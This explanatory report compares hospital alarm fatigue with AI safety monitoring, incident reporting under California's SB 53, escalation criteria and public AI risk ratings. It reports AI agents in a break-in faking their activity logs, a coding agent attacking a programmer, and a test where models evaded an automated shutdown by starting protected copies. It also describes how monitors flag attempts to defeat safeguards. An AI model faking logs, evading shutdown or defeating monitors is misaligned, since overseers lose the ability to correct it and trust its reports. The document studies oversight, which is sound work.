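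The review *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (Ferreira, Carrajola and Catalão, 2026) reports that 72 to 99 percent of alarms were nonactionable in older studies, and up to 94 percent in newer evidence summaries. Staff may not realize how high the share is. *A brief questionnaire for measuring alarm fatigue in nurses and physicians* cites a survey at a large German hospital in which intensive care staff estimated it at 56 percent. The public also greatly underestimates how many tornado warnings are false.

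A nurse with two patients in the unit with 600,452 alarms would hear one every 44 seconds on average. Spending a minute on each would take more time than there is in a shift, so the nurse has to ignore some, even if they matter. The questionnaire paper also reports that hundreds of deaths in the United States have been linked to alarms that staff answered late or not at all. That figure doesn't separate the effect of fatigue from the effect of having too few nurses.

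### Overriding a drug alert

Many hospital computers warn a doctor who prescribes two drugs that may interact badly. The doctor can change the prescription or override the alert. In *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023) examined 7,098 of these alerts from 2020 at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia. Doctors overrode 92.2 percent of them.

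The doctors' reasons for these overrides suggest that alert fatigue was less severe than it appears. The most common reason, at 33 percent, was that they would monitor the patient as recommended, and another 27 percent said they would adjust the dose as recommended. So most of the doctors who overrode an alert said they were following its advice. They may not all have done so, but an override doesn't necessarily mean that the doctor ignored the warning.

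A high override rate also can't show fatigue by itself, because doctors may have overridden just as many alerts when the system was new. *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* cites a study with stronger evidence, in which clinicians' acceptance of alerts fell by about 30 percent with each additional alert during a patient's visit. But patients who set off many alerts may be taking more drugs for more serious illnesses, and their doctors may have better reasons to proceed despite the warnings.

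### What happens when hospitals cut alarms

Ferreira and colleagues reviewed nine studies of how nurses can manage alarms better. In one, changing the limits for heart rate and breathing rate by about 15 percent reduced nonactionable alarms by up to 43 percent. In another, the total number of alarms went up after nurses set limits for each patient. Few of the studies measured whether patients did better, which is a serious gap, since a hospital could reduce nonactionable alarms in ways that also cause staff to miss real emergencies.

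A randomized trial in nine Dutch intensive care units came closer to measuring harm by counting how often patients received drug combinations that are high-risk in intensive care. Researchers set the software to show alerts only for those combinations, and the number patients received fell by 12 percent, according to *Tailored ICU alerts lead to decrease in high-risk DDIs*, from AONL, an American association of nurse leaders. *Computerised decision support alerts for high risk drug combinations* gives this figure per 1,000 drug doses given to each patient, after adjusting for differences between patients.

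Only five of the nine units had used drug interaction alerts before. In the other four, the trial introduced alerts instead of removing them, so the result doesn't show how much of the benefit came from having fewer alerts. It does show that a short list of alerts chosen for its recipients can change what they do.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI described its own alarm system in August 2026, in the same announcement as its training pause. Automated detectors check the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and pass possible problems to more sophisticated automated investigators, which use more computing power. The investigators review the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events for signs of unauthorized access, data theft, destructive behavior or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes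 of its monitors flagging a possible problem.

If the monitors find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. Those teams have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the flag is a false positive. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The system covers all reinforcement learning and all tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It also covers any other work that Astra does with tools.

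With an advisory alert level, somebody has to make the case for acting. A plant manager who was unsure what to make of an orange terror alert could carry on as usual. OpenAI's rule puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue. Suppose the three teams study the logs for half an hour and think there is a 20 percent chance that a model really broke into something. If the page were only advisory, the researchers could correctly say that a breach was unlikely and keep working. Under the rule they have to stop, because they don't have conclusive proof that the flag is false.

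The cost-loss rule can justify such a strict default. In a hypothetical case where pausing a job for a day costs $200,000 and would prevent $20 million of harm from a real breach, the teams should continue only if they are at least 99 percent sure the flag is false.

The default also makes it easier for an engineer to stop an expensive job at 3 a.m., because colleagues can't easily blame someone for following the rule. Without the time limit, the teams could keep investigating while the job kept running.

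OpenAI's description leaves open what counts as conclusive, who decides if the safety team wants to pause and the research team doesn't, and what evidence the teams need before they stand down and restart the job. Researchers with a deadline will want their job running again as soon as possible, unlike a secretary of homeland security, who had good reason to leave a terror alert in place.

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) used companies' published frameworks and current laws to work out who controls what in a typical AI company. They found that these sources named nobody with the authority to pause work or the job of reporting incidents, though they stress that companies may have such people without saying so. OpenAI's August account names three teams, but if no one person is in charge, each team may expect another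 to act. Shapiro and Cohen suspected that this was why nobody wrote the protocols for the color-coded terror alerts.

### How many pages a small error rate produces

A monitor that is nearly always right can still produce far too many pages if it checks enough activity. For illustration, suppose a company's monitors check a million harmless model runs a day, and each false page takes one person from each team the full half hour.

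| Harmless runs that set off a page | False pages a day | Hours of work a day for each team |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 50 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 5 |

At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, the pager would go off every 86 seconds, about as often as each bed's monitor in the intensive care unit. Each team would need more than 60 people working eight-hour shifts just to answer false pages. If there were also one real breach a day, only 1 page in 1,001 would be about it.

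Checking in stages can reduce false alarms. If the first detector flags 1 percent of the harmless runs, 10,000 remain. A second stage that clears 99 percent of those leaves 100, and a third that clears 90 percent of the rest leaves 10 false pages a day. The August account doesn't include the number of pages OpenAI's staff get or how many are false, though the company promised to share more details.

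False pages are especially disruptive under a rule that stops work by default. If teams received 1,000 false pages a day and cleared 95 percent of them in time, they would still have to pause 50 harmless jobs every day. Researchers would soon want the teams to clear flags faster, and "conclusively false" could become a phrase that people type to dismiss a page, much as doctors give a reason for overriding a drug alert. The default stops a job when staff are undecided, but it doesn't help if they have learned to clear flags too quickly. A company could check for this by having someone else review a sample of cleared flags.

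### California's reporting deadlines

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires companies to escalate some incidents to the state. The Office of the Governor of California (2025) announced in September 2025 that Gavin Newsom had signed it. According to the text published by Counsel Stack, a company that develops frontier models has 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the company has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

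The report to the emergency office can be very short, but it must give the date of the incident, why it qualifies, a plain description and whether it involved internal use of a model. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025).

Fifteen days is far too long to stop an attack, but the report is mainly meant to show the government what kinds of incidents are happening. How well it does that depends on what companies must report. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that the law covers four kinds of incident, three of which require actual harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.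 New York and Illinois use the same definition.

The Hugging Face break-in was the first big test of that definition. Arnold and Llerena thought OpenAI arguably didn't have to report it, because nobody had been injured, the financial damage was limited, and it was unclear whether the models had deceived anyone or shown a higher risk of catastrophe. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that the emergency office agreed. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of the office, told state legislators on August 10 that the incident "did not meet the threshold." Later that month, outside investigators reported that the AI agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. That strengthens the case that the agents were deceptive, but the state could still say that the incident did not show a higher risk of catastrophe.

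A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable." That is reasonable, since an agency that hears about every minor break-in could develop alert fatigue too. But in this case the public learned what had happened only because Hugging Face detected the attack and OpenAI chose to explain its part five days after Hugging Face announced the breach.

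Arnold and Llerena also point out that, under the law, a company may not have to report an incident until it knows whether the incident shows a higher risk of catastrophe, even though the report is supposed to help the government find that out. They would require brief reports on many more incidents, including the theft of a model or a loss of control that harms nobody, and would let companies report the less urgent ones periodically. That seems a sensible way to gather more information without sending the state an alarm every time.

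OpenAI once opposed SB 53 but has since asked California to strengthen it, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says California will need to make sure that companies give the state enough information about serious incidents.

Even when companies report, the public will see very little of what they submit. SB 53 exempts the reports from California's public records law, and Cal OES, the state's emergency office, will publish only anonymous, combined information once a year, starting in 2027. Large developers also send the office confidential summaries of the risks of using their models internally, usually every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the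 Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

### A test of international escalation criteria

In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) propose eight criteria for identifying AI incidents that may need a response from several countries. The outcome is "escalate" if an incident requires international coordination, "alert" if countries should share information or offer help, and "discard" if no international response is needed.

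The assessor first asks whether AI helped cause the incident and whether the incident falls within the scheme's scope. Three kinds of incident then lead to immediate escalation, even if nobody has been harmed: an AI system helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft of a model's weights, and a developer losing control of a model. Gomez and colleagues took this idea from the WHO's rules, under which a country must report even a single case of smallpox.

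The assessor groups other incidents by common cause, rates the severity of the harm from 1 to 5, and checks whether the harm is spreading across borders and whether anyone can reverse it. A near miss can lead to an alert if it reveals a weakness that other systems or countries share.

Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten documented cases:

| Incident | Outcome |
|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers used Anthropic's coding tool for espionage | Escalate |
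| Users of the chatbot Grok made sexualized images of people without their consent | Escalate |
| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate |
| Russian military intelligence funded AI-generated fake news | Escalate |
| A network of websites planted Russian propaganda in AI training data | Escalate |
| A platform for AI agents left its database exposed | Alert |
| A coding agent publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its work | Alert |
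| Police in India stopped an alleged ricin plot in which AI's role was unconfirmed | Discard |
| A military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly did not warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |

Grouping incidents made a big difference in the Grok case, where users were making about 6,700 images an hour at the peak. Gomez and colleagues thought a single image might rate a 2 or 3 for severity, but that all the images together reached 4 or 5, which is high enough to escalate. SB 53 has no grouping step, so it could miss harm that builds up from many small incidents.

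But the paper also says that neither the Grok images nor the psychological harm reached 4 in any one category on a numerical scale. Two of the five escalations therefore depended on a judgment that many moderate harms add up to a severe one. That judgment may well be right, but another assessor could have disagreed.

The criteria exclude the school shooting because AI did not cause it. Yet if the allegation is true, the company's system raised an alarm and nobody passed it to the authorities. Criteria that first require AI to have caused the harm will exclude cases where people failed to escalate something that AI detected.

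Psychological harm raises another problem because it has no clear beginning or end. OpenAI estimated that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week, or 0.07 percent, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. If that number is enough to trigger escalation, the alarm will never stop and will become as uninformative as the permanently yellow American terror alert. Gomez and colleagues suggest escalating only when the rate changes abnormally, as banks do with fraud losses. AI companies would first need to agree on what to count, then measure it continuously for long enough to know what is normal.

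The test is better evidence about missed events than about false alarms. All ten cases had already attracted attention, so we can't use them to estimate how many alerts the criteria would produce in an ordinary month. Gomez and colleagues also chose the cases and judged the results themselves, and they acknowledge that other assessors might judge some cases differently.

Their test came before the Hugging Face break-in, which might qualify for immediate escalation as a loss of control. The coding agent that attacked a programmer, however, led only to an alert.

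### Who can stop the work

A doctor who sees a drug alert can cancel the prescription immediately. The AI arrangements give much less power to anyone outside the company:

| Arrangement | Who can stop work | What is not public |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's paging rule | The safety, security and research teams | Who has the final say, and how often pages are false or lead to a pause |
| SB 53 reports | The company; the reporting rules give the state no power to order a stop | The individual reports |
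| Proposed international criteria | The company; the criteria only sort incidents | Much of the evidence of danger, which only developers can see |

*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a stronger role for the US government. Companies would have to notify a federal agency of an incident within 24 hours, and the agency could coordinate an emergency effort to contain it. The agency could also investigate the cause and require all relevant companies to improve their safeguards.

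Under Ortega's proposal, each company would write down why a model does not threaten national security before releasing it. Anything that weakened one of those claims would count as an incident, so the agency would also hear about near misses. But the proposal covers only models that the public can already use, and the Hugging Face attack began in an internal test.

In 2024, California considered a more direct remedy, SB 1047, which would have required companies to have a kill switch and undergo annual outside audits. Newsom vetoed it. In August 2026, members of Congress were working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on Representative Ted Lieu's website.

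It is still unclear whether anyone at OpenAI could have stopped the Hugging Face attack sooner. The outside investigators agreed not to examine how well the company had responded. OpenAI also limited their review to 18 days of activity, although it had noticed something irregular more than a month before that period began. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since announced his own investigation.

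## Public AI risk dashboards and proposals for an AI alert level

Most people will never see the alerts sent to a safety team or the incident reports that AI companies file with California, but they can see a growing number of public ratings. Outside organizations use colors, index numbers or school grades to rate AI models and the companies that build them. No government appears to publish a general alert level for AI, although there are proposals for one.

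### Shanghai's green, yellow and red zones

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, has produced the closest thing to a traffic light for AI risk. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports tests of 18 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

The laboratory first worked out how each kind of harm could happen, considering where people use a model, who or what poses the threat, and which ability makes the harm possible. A "red line" marks an outcome that nobody should tolerate. A "yellow line" serves as an early warning by marking a threat scenario that could lead to that outcome. The two lines divide models into green, yellow and red zones. Developers can release a green model as usual and keep monitoring it. A yellow model needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model is red, developers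 should suspend its development, release or both until they have reduced the risk.

No model crossed a red line in the July 2025 results:

| Risk | Zone |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | All green |
| Uncontrolled AI research | All green |
| Self-replication | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Deception and scheming | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most yellow |
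| Biology and chemistry | Yellow not ruled out for most models |
| Collusion between AI agents | No zone |

Reasoning models work through a problem step by step before answering. Collusion has no zone because the laboratory thought it could not judge the risk from a model's capability alone.

Giving each risk its own color avoids the problem the WHO had when people mistook a measure of spread for a measure of severity. The prescribed responses make the zones look binding, but the laboratory can't order OpenAI or Alibaba to suspend anything.

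Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) published a second edition, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, in February. They updated five of the seven areas with newer models or harder tests and concluded that "current risks are manageable". Models had limited success in 17 new cyberattack scenarios, so Liu and colleagues judged the threat of advanced autonomous attacks to be low. Their summary table has no column for zones, so it doesn't show whether a risk has moved from green to yellow.

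The assessment of cyberattacks was soon out of date. By July, the Future of Life Institute was reporting that Anthropic's Mythos had found thousands of unknown flaws in virtually every major operating system and browser, and had written working attacks without human guidance. Liu and colleagues may have been right about the models they covered, which were all available by January 31. But outsiders usually can't test a model until a company releases it, and in 2026 a delay of a few months was enough to make a reassuring result misleading.

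One of their new tests shows how hard it can be to turn a result into a color. A model ran as a service on a cluster of computers, with instructions to keep the service available, while an automatic process kept shutting down its copies. To succeed, the model had to start a separate copy that the process would not touch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended reasoning did this in 70 percent of runs, while many models never did. Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in only 20 percent of runs but started more than three copies in 80 percent.

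A high success rate could mean that a model is good at escaping control, or that it is good at system administration and followed its instructions. Somebody has to decide which before rating the result green or yellow. The test also used models from the first edition, so it can't show whether newer ones behave differently. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a determined attacker might get more out of a model than they did, and that they sometimes relied on test scores because there were no studies of how much a model helps real people do harm.

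### Concordia AI's risk index

Concordia AI, which helped write the framework behind the Shanghai zones, runs its own monitoring platform. At launch, it covered models from 15 developers in four areas: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Each model gets a capability score for dangerous knowledge and skills, and a safety score based on tests such as whether it refuses harmful requests and resists attempts to trick it into answering them. Concordia combines the two into a Risk Index, which is higher for models that are more capable and less safe.

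Very different models can get the same index. Suppose, using an invented formula, that the index is a model's capability score multiplied by the share of safety tests it fails. A model with a capability score of 80 that fails a quarter of the tests gets 20, and so does a model with a score of 25 that fails four-fifths of them. If a thief steals both and removes their safeguards so that they fail every test, the first model's index rises to 80 and the second's only to 25. Someone worried about theft should therefore focus more on the first model, even though the two start with the same index.

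Concordia partly gets around this by listing the models for which no other model is both more capable and less safe. In 2025, most models on the list were reasoning models, which were much more capable than other models but about equally safe.

In its first report, for the third quarter of 2025, Concordia found that the highest index reached by any model had risen over the past year by 50 percent for loss of control, 38 percent for biology, 31 percent for cyberattacks and 17 percent for chemistry. Because these figures track record highs, they could only rise or stay the same. Some model families improved, including DeepSeek's and Alibaba's Qwen, whose indices spiked early in three of the areas and then fell.

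OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low indices. Within a year, models from both companies had broken into real systems during tests. The index gives a model credit for refusing harmful requests from users, but a model can do that well and still behave recklessly when it works on its own. A reader who saw only the low index would therefore have had little warning of the break-ins.

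In May 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while loss-of-control safety was stagnating. A single overall index could have hidden this split by combining the two trends into one score.

Concordia launched version 2.0 of the platform on July 19, and on August 12 it reported that risk indices had risen "severalfold" as multiple models crossed a "key threshold". The increase was much larger than any change it reported in 2025. If Concordia also changed its tests or formula for the new version, that could explain some of the increase, and the new figures may not be comparable with the old ones. People who read only the headline would have learned that something had become worse, but not which models had crossed which threshold or what to do about it.

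### Grades for companies

The AI Safety Index looks more like a school report. Seven outside experts review evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, and the Future of Life Institute averages their grades. The edition published in July 2026 gave these results:

| Company | Grade | Score | Grade in winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C |
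| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Not graded |

Unlike a record high, a grade can fall as well as rise. Four companies' grades fell and one company's rose. The highest grade any of the nine companies received for "existential safety", their preparation for AI that could threaten human survival, was a D+.

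Some of the grade changes depend on rounding. A C+ starts at 2.3, so OpenAI missed it by 0.02 points. If all seven reviewers graded every area and the areas counted equally, OpenAI's score is the average of 42 grades, and raising about three of them by one step would have kept it at C+. Google DeepMind also got a C, with a score 0.27 points lower than OpenAI's. Readers can see this in the published scores, but the letter grades are easier to remember.

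The grades are for companies, not models, so the company behind Mythos could get the highest grade even though its model was able to attack nearly every operating system. Someone who took an F to mean the greatest danger would worry most about Mistral.

The grades also depend on openness. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, including whether a company answered the institute's own survey. A careful but secretive company could therefore get a low grade. That is partly deserved, since outsiders can't check safety work they can't see, but it makes a low grade harder to interpret.

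The index does recommend actions to the companies it grades. The institute advised OpenAI to promise to notify the authorities when a model crosses a risk threshold and to remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group. It advised Z.ai, a Chinese developer, to publish a full safety framework. In November, staff from Z.ai and Concordia published one, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), for models whose weights anyone can download. Judging by the timing, the bad grade may have helped, but Chinese regulators were also paying more attention to such risks. There seems to be no published study of whether any of these displays has changed what companies, officials or the public do.

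### Who stands behind the ratings

Unlike an AI company that rates its own model, the three organizations aren't trying to sell what they rate, but they have other interests. Tse and colleagues describe Concordia as an independent social enterprise, yet Concordia may find it awkward to publish a very poor score for a developer whose staff it has just worked with.

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter AI rules. In September 2026 it signed a letter to Senate leaders, published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), that called for binding safety standards and said AI companies couldn't be trusted to set their own rules. Poor grades support that argument, which gives the institute an interest in the results. It partly addresses this conflict by leaving the grading to outside experts and publishing the evidence they used, although it keeps each reviewer's grades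 confidential. A company that gets an F can still complain that the grader wanted it to fail, much as voters in 2004 wondered whether a terror alert served the president.

Donors can matter too. Nobody takes a profit from a nonprofit's ratings, but readers can't tell from its nonprofit status who paid for them or what those donors hoped to see.

### Proposals for a single level

The most literal proposal for an AI alert level is the AI Development Readiness Condition, or AI-DRC, a five-level global scale modeled on DEFCON. Level 5 means AI is at an early stage, and level 1 means threats are imminent. The scale is meant to let governments attach safety measures to the levels and to make AI easier for the public to discuss. The proposal does not define the three levels in between, set any triggers or name anyone to choose the current level. No government or international body appears to have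 adopted it.

AI-DRC also confuses how advanced AI is with how much danger it poses. If a company built an extremely capable model and kept it under excellent control, the model's capability would call for a level near 1, but the danger it posed might not. AI-DRC also borrows DEFCON's numbered levels without attaching response plans to them, as DEFCON does.

An American proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), has more substance. Federal agencies and national laboratories would define hazard levels for AI models, along with the safeguards each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies and laboratories would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months. Federal examiners would work inside the companies to check that the safeguards match the risk.

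These levels would be binding, like biosafety levels, and would apply to individual models instead of the whole world. The public wouldn't need to react to them, just as people who live near a laboratory don't have to do anything when it starts work on a more dangerous microbe. The plan would also take the decision away from companies that lose money when they are cautious. Its weak point is the six-month deadline, since Anthropic struggled for several years to define its own higher levels.

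Either proposal would need shared definitions. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) argues that companies' thresholds differ so much that outsiders struggle to verify whether a model has crossed one or to compare what different companies require. It also warns that, without common minimum thresholds, companies could compete to be the least strict.

### Official warnings without a level

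Governments mostly warn about AI in reports and speeches. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, also publishes charts of what the best models can do. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models began completing expert-level cyber tasks in 2025, up from only apprentice-level tasks two years earlier. The charts plot the best result so far, so they show progress well but, like Concordia's record highs, can never show that the danger has fallen.

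In October 2026, AISI warned developers in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* that AI progress had outpaced several of the practices used to manage its risks. It offered to help them agree on better practices but said it was not seeking to impose requirements.

China's warnings have become more specific over time. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, traces them from a 2024 framework that left open the possibility that future AI might copy itself and seek power. In May 2026, regulators issued guidelines for AI agents that require developers to improve how they detect, block and recover from improper behavior. In July, a forum in Shanghai released five sets of results, including grading standards and emergency plans, according to Yicai's *多份AI安全治理成果在上海集中发布* (2026). None of these measures is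 a public alert level, but one would need both grading standards and emergency plans.

The clearest official warning so far came from the US National Security Agency, which protects sensitive government communications. In early December 2026, after new disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic, it urged "immediate" action to upgrade cryptography standards, the methods that keep data secret (Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*). People who run computer systems could see from the warning what was at risk and what they should do, whereas a change in alert level from yellow to orange would have given them much less information.

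The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, has proposed making such warnings routine. According to a Chinese translation, Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026), the Commerce Department would publish a security assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese model's release, and the federal cybersecurity agency would issue alerts. That is much faster than a twice-yearly report card, but many of these assessments would probably end in "cannot rule out", as OpenAI's first tests of its own Astra model did.

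### The displays compared

The displays and proposals differ a good deal in who can act on them and whether a rating can improve:

| Scheme | What it shows | Who could act on it | What a worse rating calls for | Can it improve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai zones | Risk from models, by area | Developers and regulators | Stronger safeguards, then suspension | Yes, in principle |
| Concordia's index | Capability and safety combined | Developers and policymakers | Left to the reader | A model family's index can, but the record high can't |
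| AI Safety Index | Companies' safety practices | Companies and legislators | Specific recommendations | Yes |
| AI-DRC (proposed) | AI progress and danger worldwide | Governments | Measures nobody has defined | Not specified |
| US hazard levels (proposed) | Hazard of a model | Developers and federal examiners | Required safeguards | Not specified |

Hardly any of this is useful to an ordinary person on the day a rating changes. Parents can respond to a smog alert by keeping a child indoors that afternoon, but they have no similar precaution to take if Concordia's index for biological risk doubles. They could write to a legislator or choose a different chatbot, but neither is urgent, and a chatbot with better safeguards wouldn't protect them from someone else's misuse of a less safe one.

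The ratings are more useful to people who can act on them. A hospital's security staff might install updates faster after learning that models had become much better at finding software flaws. A legislator could use the AI Safety Index to ask a company why it had dropped a promise. Both would learn more from the details than from the color or letter grade, though the color or grade may prompt them to read the details.

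A measure of danger from AI as a whole would be even harder to lower than a company's capability levels. Better safeguards could make a company's own product less risky, but once the company publishes a model's weights, people can keep copies and remove the safeguards. The danger from that model may remain even if the company's next model is safer.

### Would one public level add anything?

The best argument for a single level is that people notice when it changes, as American voters did when the terror alert went to orange in February 2003. A change in an AI level might draw attention to a report that few people would otherwise open. A single level would also give officials in different countries a common reference, which they lack while one company uses the label "Critical" and another uses "ASL-3".

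An alert level would also create a record. If an agency published every change with the date and the reasons, researchers could later check whether it had acted too late or too often. Winson and colleagues could judge volcano observatories only because the observatories had kept such records. The record would be useful even if the public ignored the level.

But a general level probably would not tell people much they don't already suspect. In the coalition letter from ARI, the signatories describe rising public concern about AI and complain that neither the public nor lawmakers have any meaningful insight into what the models can do. If that is right, people are already worried but lack specifics, which a number from 1 to 5 would not provide. A level lower than people expected might be more informative, since it could reassure them, but the agency announcing it would have the usual fear of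 blame.

Combining several dangers into one level is another problem. Suppose an agency tracks the seven risks in the Shanghai scheme and, to use an invented number, each is raised a fifth of the time, independently of the others. If the overall level matches the worst of the seven, it will be raised 79 percent of the time, since the chance that none is raised is 0.8⁷, or 21 percent. People would get used to the raised level, as they did to permanent yellow. If the agency averages the risks instead, the average can hide a single extreme danger. One risk at 5 and six at 1 average about 1.6, which rounds to a mild 2.

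The dangers also call for different responses. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, recommends quick containment for harms that are frequent and spread fast, long-term monitoring for effects that build up slowly, and pre-release tests for harms that might be irreversible. Officials can't tell from a single alert level which of these responses is needed. The report also describes the conditions that could set off catastrophic risks as poorly understood, so it would be hard to write a trigger for them in advance.

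An international alert level would also lack evidence. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 percent had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Without a reporting duty like the one for new influenza viruses, an international level would mostly reflect incidents in the few countries that report them, or what companies chose to disclose.

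Countries would also have to agree on who sets the alert level. On September 13, 2026, China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned that American models such as Mythos could threaten China's critical infrastructure, according to The Straits Times. The Washington think tank's plan for 72-hour assessments covers Chinese models. Both concerns may be justified, but each side would have reason to suspect the other of raising the level to hurt a competitor's sales.
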